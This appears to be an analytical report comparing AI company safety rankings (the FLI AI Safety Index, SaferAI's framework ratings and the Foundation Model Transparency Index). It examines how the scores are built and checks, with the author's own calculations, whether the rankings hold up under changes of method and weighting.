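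However, the network is only an illustration, and the Berkeley study does not estimate phishing risk. The researchers acknowledge that there is no standard way to convert test results into the probabilities that such a network needs. The evidence also includes a rough quadrupling of recorded phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, which is hard to attribute to AI because criminals had other reasons to send more emails.

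They recommend starting with small networks for a few of the most important thresholds and combining test results, incident records and expert opinion. Researchers should then check the networks against new incidents and regularly revise their structure as well as their numbers. Governments and companies would also have to agree on what to do at a given probability, such as monitoring more closely or restricting release. The researchers think society has to decide what level of risk is intolerable, since a network can't determine that.

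### What developers commit to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitment allowed them to define that point by a model's capabilities instead of a risk estimate, and most did.

SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks, and the highest scores for defining a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. Stelling and colleagues found that no company combined a severity with a probability. Reviewers for the 2026 *AI Safety Index* also found that companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative.

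xAI and OpenAI came closest to setting a numerical risk limit, but they quantified only the harm, not its likelihood. xAI's framework referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if thousands of people died or were gravely injured, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures don't show which company would accept more risk, because that also depends on likelihood. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss has the same expected cost as a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss.

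OpenAI also had a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. It would be met if progress equal to a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. This is more precise than "meaningful uplift", but it measures capability, not risk.

The frameworks were just as vague about how well safeguards have to work. None set a measurable standard, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a model's restrictions succeed. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for its misaligned-AI thresholds, which it called exploratory. Stelling and colleagues also found almost no sign that companies had asked the public or outside experts how much risk to accept.

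Some companies' limits could change depending on what their competitors do. In the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Each company's contribution may be small, but if they all reason this way, no limit applies to the total risk.

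### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The 2025 Code requires signatories to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, but these estimates can be qualitative. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable and does not have to express it as a number.

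California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. The framework has to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses those thresholds. This is weaker than the Berkeley study's description of the law, which says it requires measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, but the law sets no maximum probability for that risk.

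A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator could check a promise to keep the mean yearly probability of such an incident below 0.1%, at least by examining the developer's calculations. Proving that a developer had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be much harder.

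## How the company rankings are calculated

Some laws require developers to publish safety frameworks without grading them. Non-profit groups and university researchers do the grading, and their methods differ a great deal. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts for grades. SaferAI fills in a rubric, a list of criteria with fixed weights and a written scale. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses.

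### The evidence behind the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, most recently in July 2026. To choose companies for the latest edition, the institute's staff looked at Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and at which companies were still investing in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although it had no model among the leaders when they chose the companies in April.

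The Index has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, evaluates, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very capable systems, monitoring of models inside the company |
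| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model, signing the EU's Code of Practice |

Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Not answering probably hurt the other four companies' scores, both because the reviewers had less evidence about them and because answering the survey is one of the indicators.

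The Index takes some of its evidence from other rankings. SaferAI designed the four indicators for safety frameworks and shared the evidence it had gathered for its own ratings. The Existential Safety domain uses a list of research papers from AI Lab Watch, a one-person project. The Index is therefore not fully independent of either project, although its own reviewers give all the grades.

For each domain, staff put the evidence into a grading sheet. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies as if they worked under American or European rules. They list relevant provisions of EU and US state law as a point of reference, but the Future of Life Institute leaves reviewers free to apply their own standards.

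### From seven reviewers to one score

The seven reviewers include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each reviewer reads the evidence for a domain, decides which indicators matter most, and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain instead of scoring each indicator. Reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise, so some domains may have fewer graders than others.

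The organisers convert the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and average twice. With invented grades from three reviewers, the calculation looks like this:

```
Grades for one domain:   B, C+, D
Domain score:            (3.0 + 2.3 + 1.0) / 3 = 2.1
Overall score:           the average of the six domain scores
```

The six domains count equally, so an indicator tends to count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, each of the four in Governance & Accountability would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1.7%. The actual shares depend on the weights reviewers choose, which they do not have to state.

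These are the results from July 2026, with the overall scores from December 2025 for comparison:

| Company | Score | Grade | Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
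| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

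The overall grades fit a rule of rounding down, where a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, while its 2.31 in December was a C+. The scorecard marks this as a decline, although the score fell by only 0.03, and elsewhere the same report still lists OpenAI's result as a C+. If the domain letters are also rounded down, that would explain why their average is lower than the published score. For xAI, the letters average 0.45, while the published score is 0.65.

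Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. Changes to the Index may account for some of the declines. The organisers added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Trager joined the panel, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time. Google DeepMind's drop of 0.07 is too small to interpret. The drops of about half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are probably too large for these changes to explain, but outsiders can't check because the organisers keep individual grades confidential.

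### What the reviewers rewarded and penalised

The reviewers' published comments partly explain their grades. Three companies received a C+ in Risk Assessment, with OpenAI's average score slightly higher than the other two. Reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests and its use of outside testers. However, none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of wide internal use.

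The grades for xAI draw on different kinds of evidence. The company failed Current Harms after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors. Reviewers gave it a D for Safety Frameworks, with some credit for working out how attacks might unfold, but noted that nobody at the company has defined authority to make safety decisions. It failed Existential Safety because reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

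Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Stopping them is very hard once the model is public. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit but, as Stelling and colleagues note, did not publish one.

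### SaferAI's rubric

SaferAI's assessors read only the published frameworks, which came to more than 100 pages for twelve companies. The first version of the ratings, in 2024, also used research papers and system cards, the reports that companies publish about individual models. Stelling and colleagues dropped these sources because some companies publish far more than others. A paper may also describe something a company tried once and abandoned, whereas a framework is a formal commitment.

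The 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions, which correspond to the four indicators for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index. Each criterion has a checklist. The first criterion on risk tolerance, for example, asks whether the framework sets one for each kind of harm, and a description in words is enough to satisfy it. The assessors then choose one of seven scores:

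| Score | How well the framework covers the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly covered, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately covered, with important gaps |
| 75% | Covered in substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Covered comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to distinguish two middling answers. A statement that a company "may consider" doing something scores lower than a promise to do it. Companies can meet some criteria in two ways, such as thorough internal testing or thorough external testing, and the assessors count whichever is better.

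One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another gave those for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores (one per company per criterion) to check that similar passages were treated alike. The researchers published a quotation and an explanation for every score, more than 100,000 words in total.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces some of SaferAI's scores from July 2025, which show how the averaging works. These are the four criteria for decision-making, each of which counts for a quarter of that topic:

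| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for each key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| A management risk committee meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| There are rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| There are procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
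| **Average** | **44%** | **28%** | **13%** | **30%** | **40%** | **63%** |

Anthropic and xAI have almost the same score, although their frameworks have different weaknesses. xAI's framework was much clearer about who is responsible for each risk, while Anthropic's was much clearer about how the company decides whether to go ahead.

Decision-making is a quarter of the governance dimension, and governance is a quarter of the total, so each criterion in the table makes up about 1.6% of a company's overall score. If Anthropic had described a risk committee well enough to raise its score on that criterion from 0% to 75%, its overall score would have risen by 1.2 percentage points. A company can calculate the effect of any such change in advance, which it can't do with the AI Safety Index.

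The overall results in the paper by Stelling and colleagues were as follows:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Risk identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
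| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** |

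Anthropic's 34% applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the current scores may differ from the paper's.

SaferAI scores AI companies against the standard of an industry that has managed deadly risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues call this standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. When SaferAI released its scores in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that AI companies were nowhere near having strong risk management, which is accurate by that standard. Anthropic's score of 34% shows how far its framework is from that ideal, but not whether the company could reasonably have done better.

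### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues estimate what is achievable now by calculating a **peer ceiling**, which combines the highest score any company received on each criterion, using the usual weights. The last column of the decision-making table shows this ceiling for five companies. It averages 63%, although no single company scored more than 44%, because the highest scores come from different frameworks.

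Across all 65 criteria and twelve companies, the peer ceiling is 54%, which is three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score. The ceiling is useful for answering a company that calls some commitment impractical, since at least one competitor has already put something similar in writing.

The gap between the ceiling and the median also varies between dimensions. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying others. Anthropic, for instance, scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is ahead because companies can borrow from other industries. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. Copying would help less because nobody has written a good version to copy. The same is true of looking for unknown kinds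 of risk, where no company scored above 10%.

The ceiling may overstate what is feasible, because a company, especially a small one, may be able to adopt any one of the leading practices but not all of them at once.

Scoring errors also push the ceiling up, because the ceiling uses only the highest score on each criterion. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion, but assessors have a 10% chance of giving each one 50% by mistake. The probability that at least one company gets 50% is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, so the ceiling for that criterion will usually be double what it should be. Scores that are too low do not cancel this out, because one correct score keeps the ceiling at 25%. The reviewers' checks presumably caught many errors, but the true ceiling is probably somewhat below 54%. Adding companies can also raise the ceiling, even if no existing framework improves, but can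 never lower it.

### Yes-or-no questions about disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only what companies tell the public about their main models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ask yes-or-no questions about topics such as the source of the training data, the computing power used and how the company monitors a model after release. The maximum score is 100 points. A company that openly describes a dangerous model can score higher than one that discloses little about a safe model.

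The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, the latest edition, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Some companies that release their models openly, including DeepSeek and Meta, still scored low.

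The 18-point drop comes from comparing averages based on different sets of companies and questions. In 2025, the researchers added questions about data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. New companies can lower the average even if the others' scores stay the same. If ten companies averaged 58 and three newcomers scored 20 each, the average would fall to about 49 without any company becoming more secretive. To measure the trend, the researchers would have to compare the same companies on the same questions.

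### Smaller and earlier scorings

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored companies against a weighted list of actions that he thought would help avert catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues report that it gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A single assessor is likely to apply the same standards to every company, but the scores depend on that person's view of what matters. The site also depends on Stein-Perlman to keep it current. He last updated it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything the companies have done since then.

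In an earlier scoring from 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 15 researchers judge how well companies were meeting 42 policies from *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a British government document. No company met more than 82% of them. The centre also published its spreadsheet so readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed. The 82% is not comparable with SaferAI's 34% because the two groups measured companies against different lists.

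In 2024, researchers at GovAI proposed a rubric that grades safety frameworks from A to F on each of seven broad criteria, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues drew on this work but used 65 criteria, partly because they thought criteria such as "robustness" were too general for a company to know what to change.

### Expert grades and fixed rubrics

An expert can recognise when one flaw makes the rest of a framework worthless. Suppose a framework scores 75% on nine equally weighted criteria and 0% on a tenth, which covers who has the power to stop a release. Its rubric score would be 67.5%, but an expert might reasonably fail it because its other promises won't matter if nobody can enforce them. The AI Safety Index's reviewers reasoned this way about xAI, whose thresholds they considered effectively non-binding.

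Experts can also consider factors that a rubric's designers did not foresee. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development had undermined safety frameworks at every company. SaferAI's rubric would lower Anthropic's score for a weaker promise, but it has no way to count the effect on competitors.

Reviewers with this freedom may not apply the same standard to every company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, but in their comments the reviewers explicitly counted the reversal only against Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute. They may have had good reasons, since press reports had linked Anthropic's model to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. But outsiders can't tell how much the reversal lowered Anthropic's grade, or whether the reviewers would have penalised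 the other three under a fixed rule.

Reviewers may also differ in how strict they are. If the strictest ones happened to grade Existential Safety, every company would look worse in that domain than in the others. This would hardly affect the rankings, but it would weaken the claim that existential safety is the industry's weakest area.

A rubric makes disagreements over scores easier to settle. A company that thinks it deserved 50% on a criterion instead of 25% can read SaferAI's explanation, point to the relevant passage in its framework and calculate the effect on its total. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that any change in a company's score between two years has to come from the framework or from the scoring.

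Fixed criteria still require judgement. SaferAI's researchers had to choose the weights, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%. Their criteria also mostly test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold that is far too high to be useful. Experts are more likely to notice this if the company discloses enough for them to judge. A published rubric also lets a company improve its score by adding the right sentences to its framework.

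Yes-or-no questions leave the least room for judgement, but they lose the most detail. A company that publishes one vague paragraph about its training data may get the same point as one that publishes a full inventory, or the same zero as one that publishes nothing, depending on how much disclosure the researchers require for a "yes".

A rubric is better for tracking what companies promise in writing, while expert grading is better for judging whether those promises amount to a credible plan. But the AI Safety Index is less transparent than it could be. Its organisers could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously, along with the indicators that the reviewer weighted most heavily. Readers could then see whether a C meant that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half gave a D.

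## Whether the rankings agree and survive changes of method

A ranking is reliable if other competent assessors would put the companies in much the same order and small changes to the method would not change that order. A reliable ranking can still measure the wrong thing, but a company's place is weak evidence about the company if it depends on a minor choice of method.

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI publish enough figures for some tests of whether the rankings agree and survive changes of method. SaferAI's scores here come from the revised version of a paper that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) first published as *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All the rank correlations, recalculated scores and error estimates below are this report's own calculations from published figures.

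### How closely the rankings agree

Five companies appear both in SaferAI's paper and in the December 2025 edition of the Index, which is the closest to it in time.

| Company | Rank in the Index | Rank in SaferAI's paper | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (34%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 2 (33%) | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 4 (20%) | 1 | 1 |
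| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 5 (16%) | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 5 (1.10) | 3 (21%) | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For *n* companies:

```
1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))
= 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24)
= 0.7
```

With only five companies, a correlation of 0.7 could arise by chance. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 agree with SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time.

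The correlation also depends on two near ties. xAI was only 0.07 points ahead of Meta in the Index, and Meta was about one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's table. Swapping either pair would raise it to 0.9, and swapping both would make the rankings identical. Meta did overtake xAI in the July 2026 Index, so that edition's correlation with the same SaferAI scores is 0.9.

The more serious disagreement is over Google DeepMind. The Index put it almost a full grade point above Meta, while SaferAI put it slightly below. AI Lab Watch, the one-person scorecard, also scores Google DeepMind higher, at 20% to Meta's 5%.

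AI Lab Watch's category scores agree with the Index on information sharing but not on planning. For sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0%. The Index's December 2025 grades for information sharing put the five companies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For planning, Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and the other three 0%. In the Index's closest domain, Existential Safety, reviewers gave OpenAI the same D as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This may not be a real disagreement, because the two categories cover different things. Stein-Perlman also cautions that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" on his site.

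The Index borrows evidence from both of the other projects, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own. If SaferAI's staff overlooked a passage in a framework, the Index's reviewers could easily overlook it too.

SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks it rated, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. That framework, G42's, came third. People who help write a framework will probably include what they think a good one needs, so it should do well on their own rubric even if they score it fairly. The Index doesn't cover G42, so it can't be used to check this score.

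### Scope, measurement and weights

Rating agencies also disagree about companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, compared six ESG rating agencies and found pairwise correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from the major agencies, by contrast, are almost perfectly correlated. The 0.7 correlation for AI companies is near the top of the ESG range, though it is a rank correlation based on far fewer companies.

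Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope is what a rating covers. One agency might count lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- Measurement is how an agency assesses something that both cover. One might judge the treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Weights are how much each part counts towards the total.

"Aggregate Confusion" attributed 56% of the divergence between ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights. If the raters had agreed on what to cover and how to weight it, more than half of their disagreement would have remained.

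Stelling and colleagues say they disagree with the Index over Google DeepMind and Meta mainly because they score only frameworks, while other assessments also count safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling, for which it scored 41%, the highest of the twelve. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

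The Index's Safety Frameworks domain has roughly the same scope as SaferAI's ratings, so it offers a test of whether scope is the main reason for the disagreement. If it were, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta should mostly disappear in that domain, but in December 2025 it did not. Reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, a difference of one grade point, compared with 0.98 for the Index as a whole. Across the five companies, the rank correlation between these domain grades and SaferAI's scores is 0.58, lower than the 0.7 for the overall scores, though the 0.58 is imprecise because several companies share a grade.

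The two groups considered similar documents under the same four headings and still disagreed. Either they judged the same passages differently or the Index's reviewers gave more weight to the parts where Google DeepMind does well. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. A reviewer who accepted all of SaferAI's scores and gave risk treatment a little over a third of the weight would put Google DeepMind only slightly ahead. This suggests that measurement accounts for a good part of the gap, as it does for ESG ratings.

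By July 2026, the gap in the Safety Frameworks domain had narrowed to a C versus a C-. The companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the narrower gap doesn't show whether the earlier grades were wrong.

Companies' scores can also differ greatly between rubrics even when their order is the same. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, while SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%.

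### Changing the weights

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends testing a composite score by varying choices such as which indicators to use and how to scale, weight and combine them. If a modest change reorders the results, the publisher should tell readers.

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, at 25% each. Doubling one dimension's weight raises its share to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each. The table gives the recalculated scores for seven of the twelve companies. These scores could be off by up to half a percentage point because the published dimension scores are whole percentages. In the revised paper, Google DeepMind's governance score is 11% and Microsoft's is 24%, slightly lower than in an earlier version.

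| Company | Equal weights | Risk identification doubled | Analysis and evaluation doubled | Risk treatment doubled | Governance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 18.4 |
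| Microsoft | 18.0 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

OpenAI takes first place if risk identification counts double, or if analysis and evaluation does. Google DeepMind passes Meta if risk treatment counts double, but falls behind Microsoft if governance does.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Lowering the weight of governance from 25% to 19%, with the other three weights kept equal to each other, ties the two companies. If the four weights are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely, Anthropic ranks above OpenAI 57% of the time, and Meta ranks above Google DeepMind 70% of the time.

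The ranking also depends on how the dimension scores are combined. In an ordinary average, a high score in one dimension makes up for a low score in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives less credit for uneven results. With it, OpenAI leads with 33.0 to Anthropic's 32.4. Someone who thinks that good governance can't compensate for poor risk analysis has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, and the ordinary average SaferAI chose is no more objective than that.

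Broader groups are much more stable. Under equal weights, each of the four doublings and the geometric mean, Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 are always the top three, and Magic, Naver and Cohere are always the bottom three. The six companies between them change places more often. xAI, for instance, ranges from sixth to ninth. Calling Anthropic and OpenAI joint leaders would be more accurate than saying that one is ahead.

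The Index's top places are less sensitive to weights. In July 2026, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's was at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was at least as good as Meta's, so reweighting the grades can't reverse the order of these four companies. The first three all had a C+ in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI's underlying score there was slightly higher than Anthropic's, so Anthropic would lose first place only if Risk Assessment counted for nearly everything.

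This test changes only the domain weights. Reviewers also weight the indicators inside each domain, but they don't have to state those weights, so nobody outside the panel can vary them.

### Rounding and very small gaps

In July 2026, Z.ai finished fifth in the Index with 0.88, ahead of Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. Averaging the published letter grades for the six domains reverses their order, giving Z.ai 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud 0.68. The letters differ only in Governance & Accountability, where Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai must have scored higher in other domains by margins too small to change the letter grades.

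One reviewer could have decided which company came fifth. If five reviewers grade a domain and one gives Alibaba Cloud a C instead of a C-, the company's domain score rises by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, which removes Z.ai's lead.

OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C between the two latest editions was nearly as small, at 0.03 points. Three single-step changes of the same kind would account for the drop.

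The rule for converting scores to letter grades has a larger effect than either of these gaps. The Index appears to round down, and rounding to the nearest grade instead would change six of the nine grades.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
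| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of the Index's main findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If scores were rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would fail. The Future of Life Institute's website also describes a scale without pluses and minuses, in which a D is worth 1.0. Rounding down on that scale would fail five companies. The same scores can produce all three counts, so the number of failing companies is not a good measure of how the industry is doing.

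The July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute is also inconsistent about two of its own results. It lists OpenAI's overall grade as both a C, which Axios reported, and a C+. On existential safety, the text says no company exceeds a C-, which implies that at least one company reached it, but the highest grade in the scorecard is a D+. Neither inconsistency changes a company's numerical score, so it is better to compare editions by those scores than by letter grades.

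### How much the assessors agree

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different assessors agree when they score the same evidence. Outsiders can't calculate it for the Index because the organisers publish only the reviewers' averages. A domain score of 1.5 could come from four reviewers who each gave a C- or a D+, or from two who gave a B and two who gave an F.

The reviewers' comments show that they treated missing information differently. For governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. All three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although reviewers cited documented retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. They may have had other evidence in its favour, but how reviewers treat missing information could easily affect these grades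 more than what the companies did. Governance is the only domain in which Alibaba Cloud got a higher letter grade than Z.ai.

Krippendorff's alpha would be a suitable statistic for the Index. It works with any number of reviewers, even if some don't grade every domain, and can treat a B versus a C as a smaller disagreement than an A versus an F.

```
alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance
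```

Suppose two reviewers grade four companies:

| Company | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | B (3) | C (2) | 1 |
| X | C (2) | C (2) | 0 |
| Y | D (1) | D (1) | 0 |
| Z | F (0) | D (1) | 1 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.5. The average squared difference across all possible pairs of the eight grades, regardless of company, is 1.71. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 1.71, or about 0.71. Perfect agreement would give 1, and grades assigned at random would give about 0. Under a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.8, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 are good enough only for tentative conclusions.

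The organisers could publish alpha for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. But reviewers who agree that Anthropic is far ahead of Mistral will produce a high alpha even if they disagree completely about Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so readers also need a margin of error for the difference between two companies' scores to judge close results.

An invented example gives an idea of its size. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company typically vary by 0.6 points, or about two letter steps. If these variations are independent, then:

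```
margin for one domain score     = 0.6 / √4       = 0.30
margin for an overall score     = 0.30 / √6      ≈ 0.12
margin for a difference         = 0.12 × √2      ≈ 0.17
95% margin for a difference     = 1.96 × 0.17    ≈ 0.34
```

By this standard, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI in July 2026 would be just large enough to trust, as would Google DeepMind's lead over Meta and Meta's over Z.ai. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would be too small, as would all the gaps between companies ranked next to each other from fifth place to ninth.

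The real margin could be wider. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect" in ESG ratings, in which an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. If the Index's reviewers have a similar tendency, their errors won't cancel out across the six domains, and the 95% margin in this example could be as large as 0.83, which is more than any gap between neighbours in the Index.

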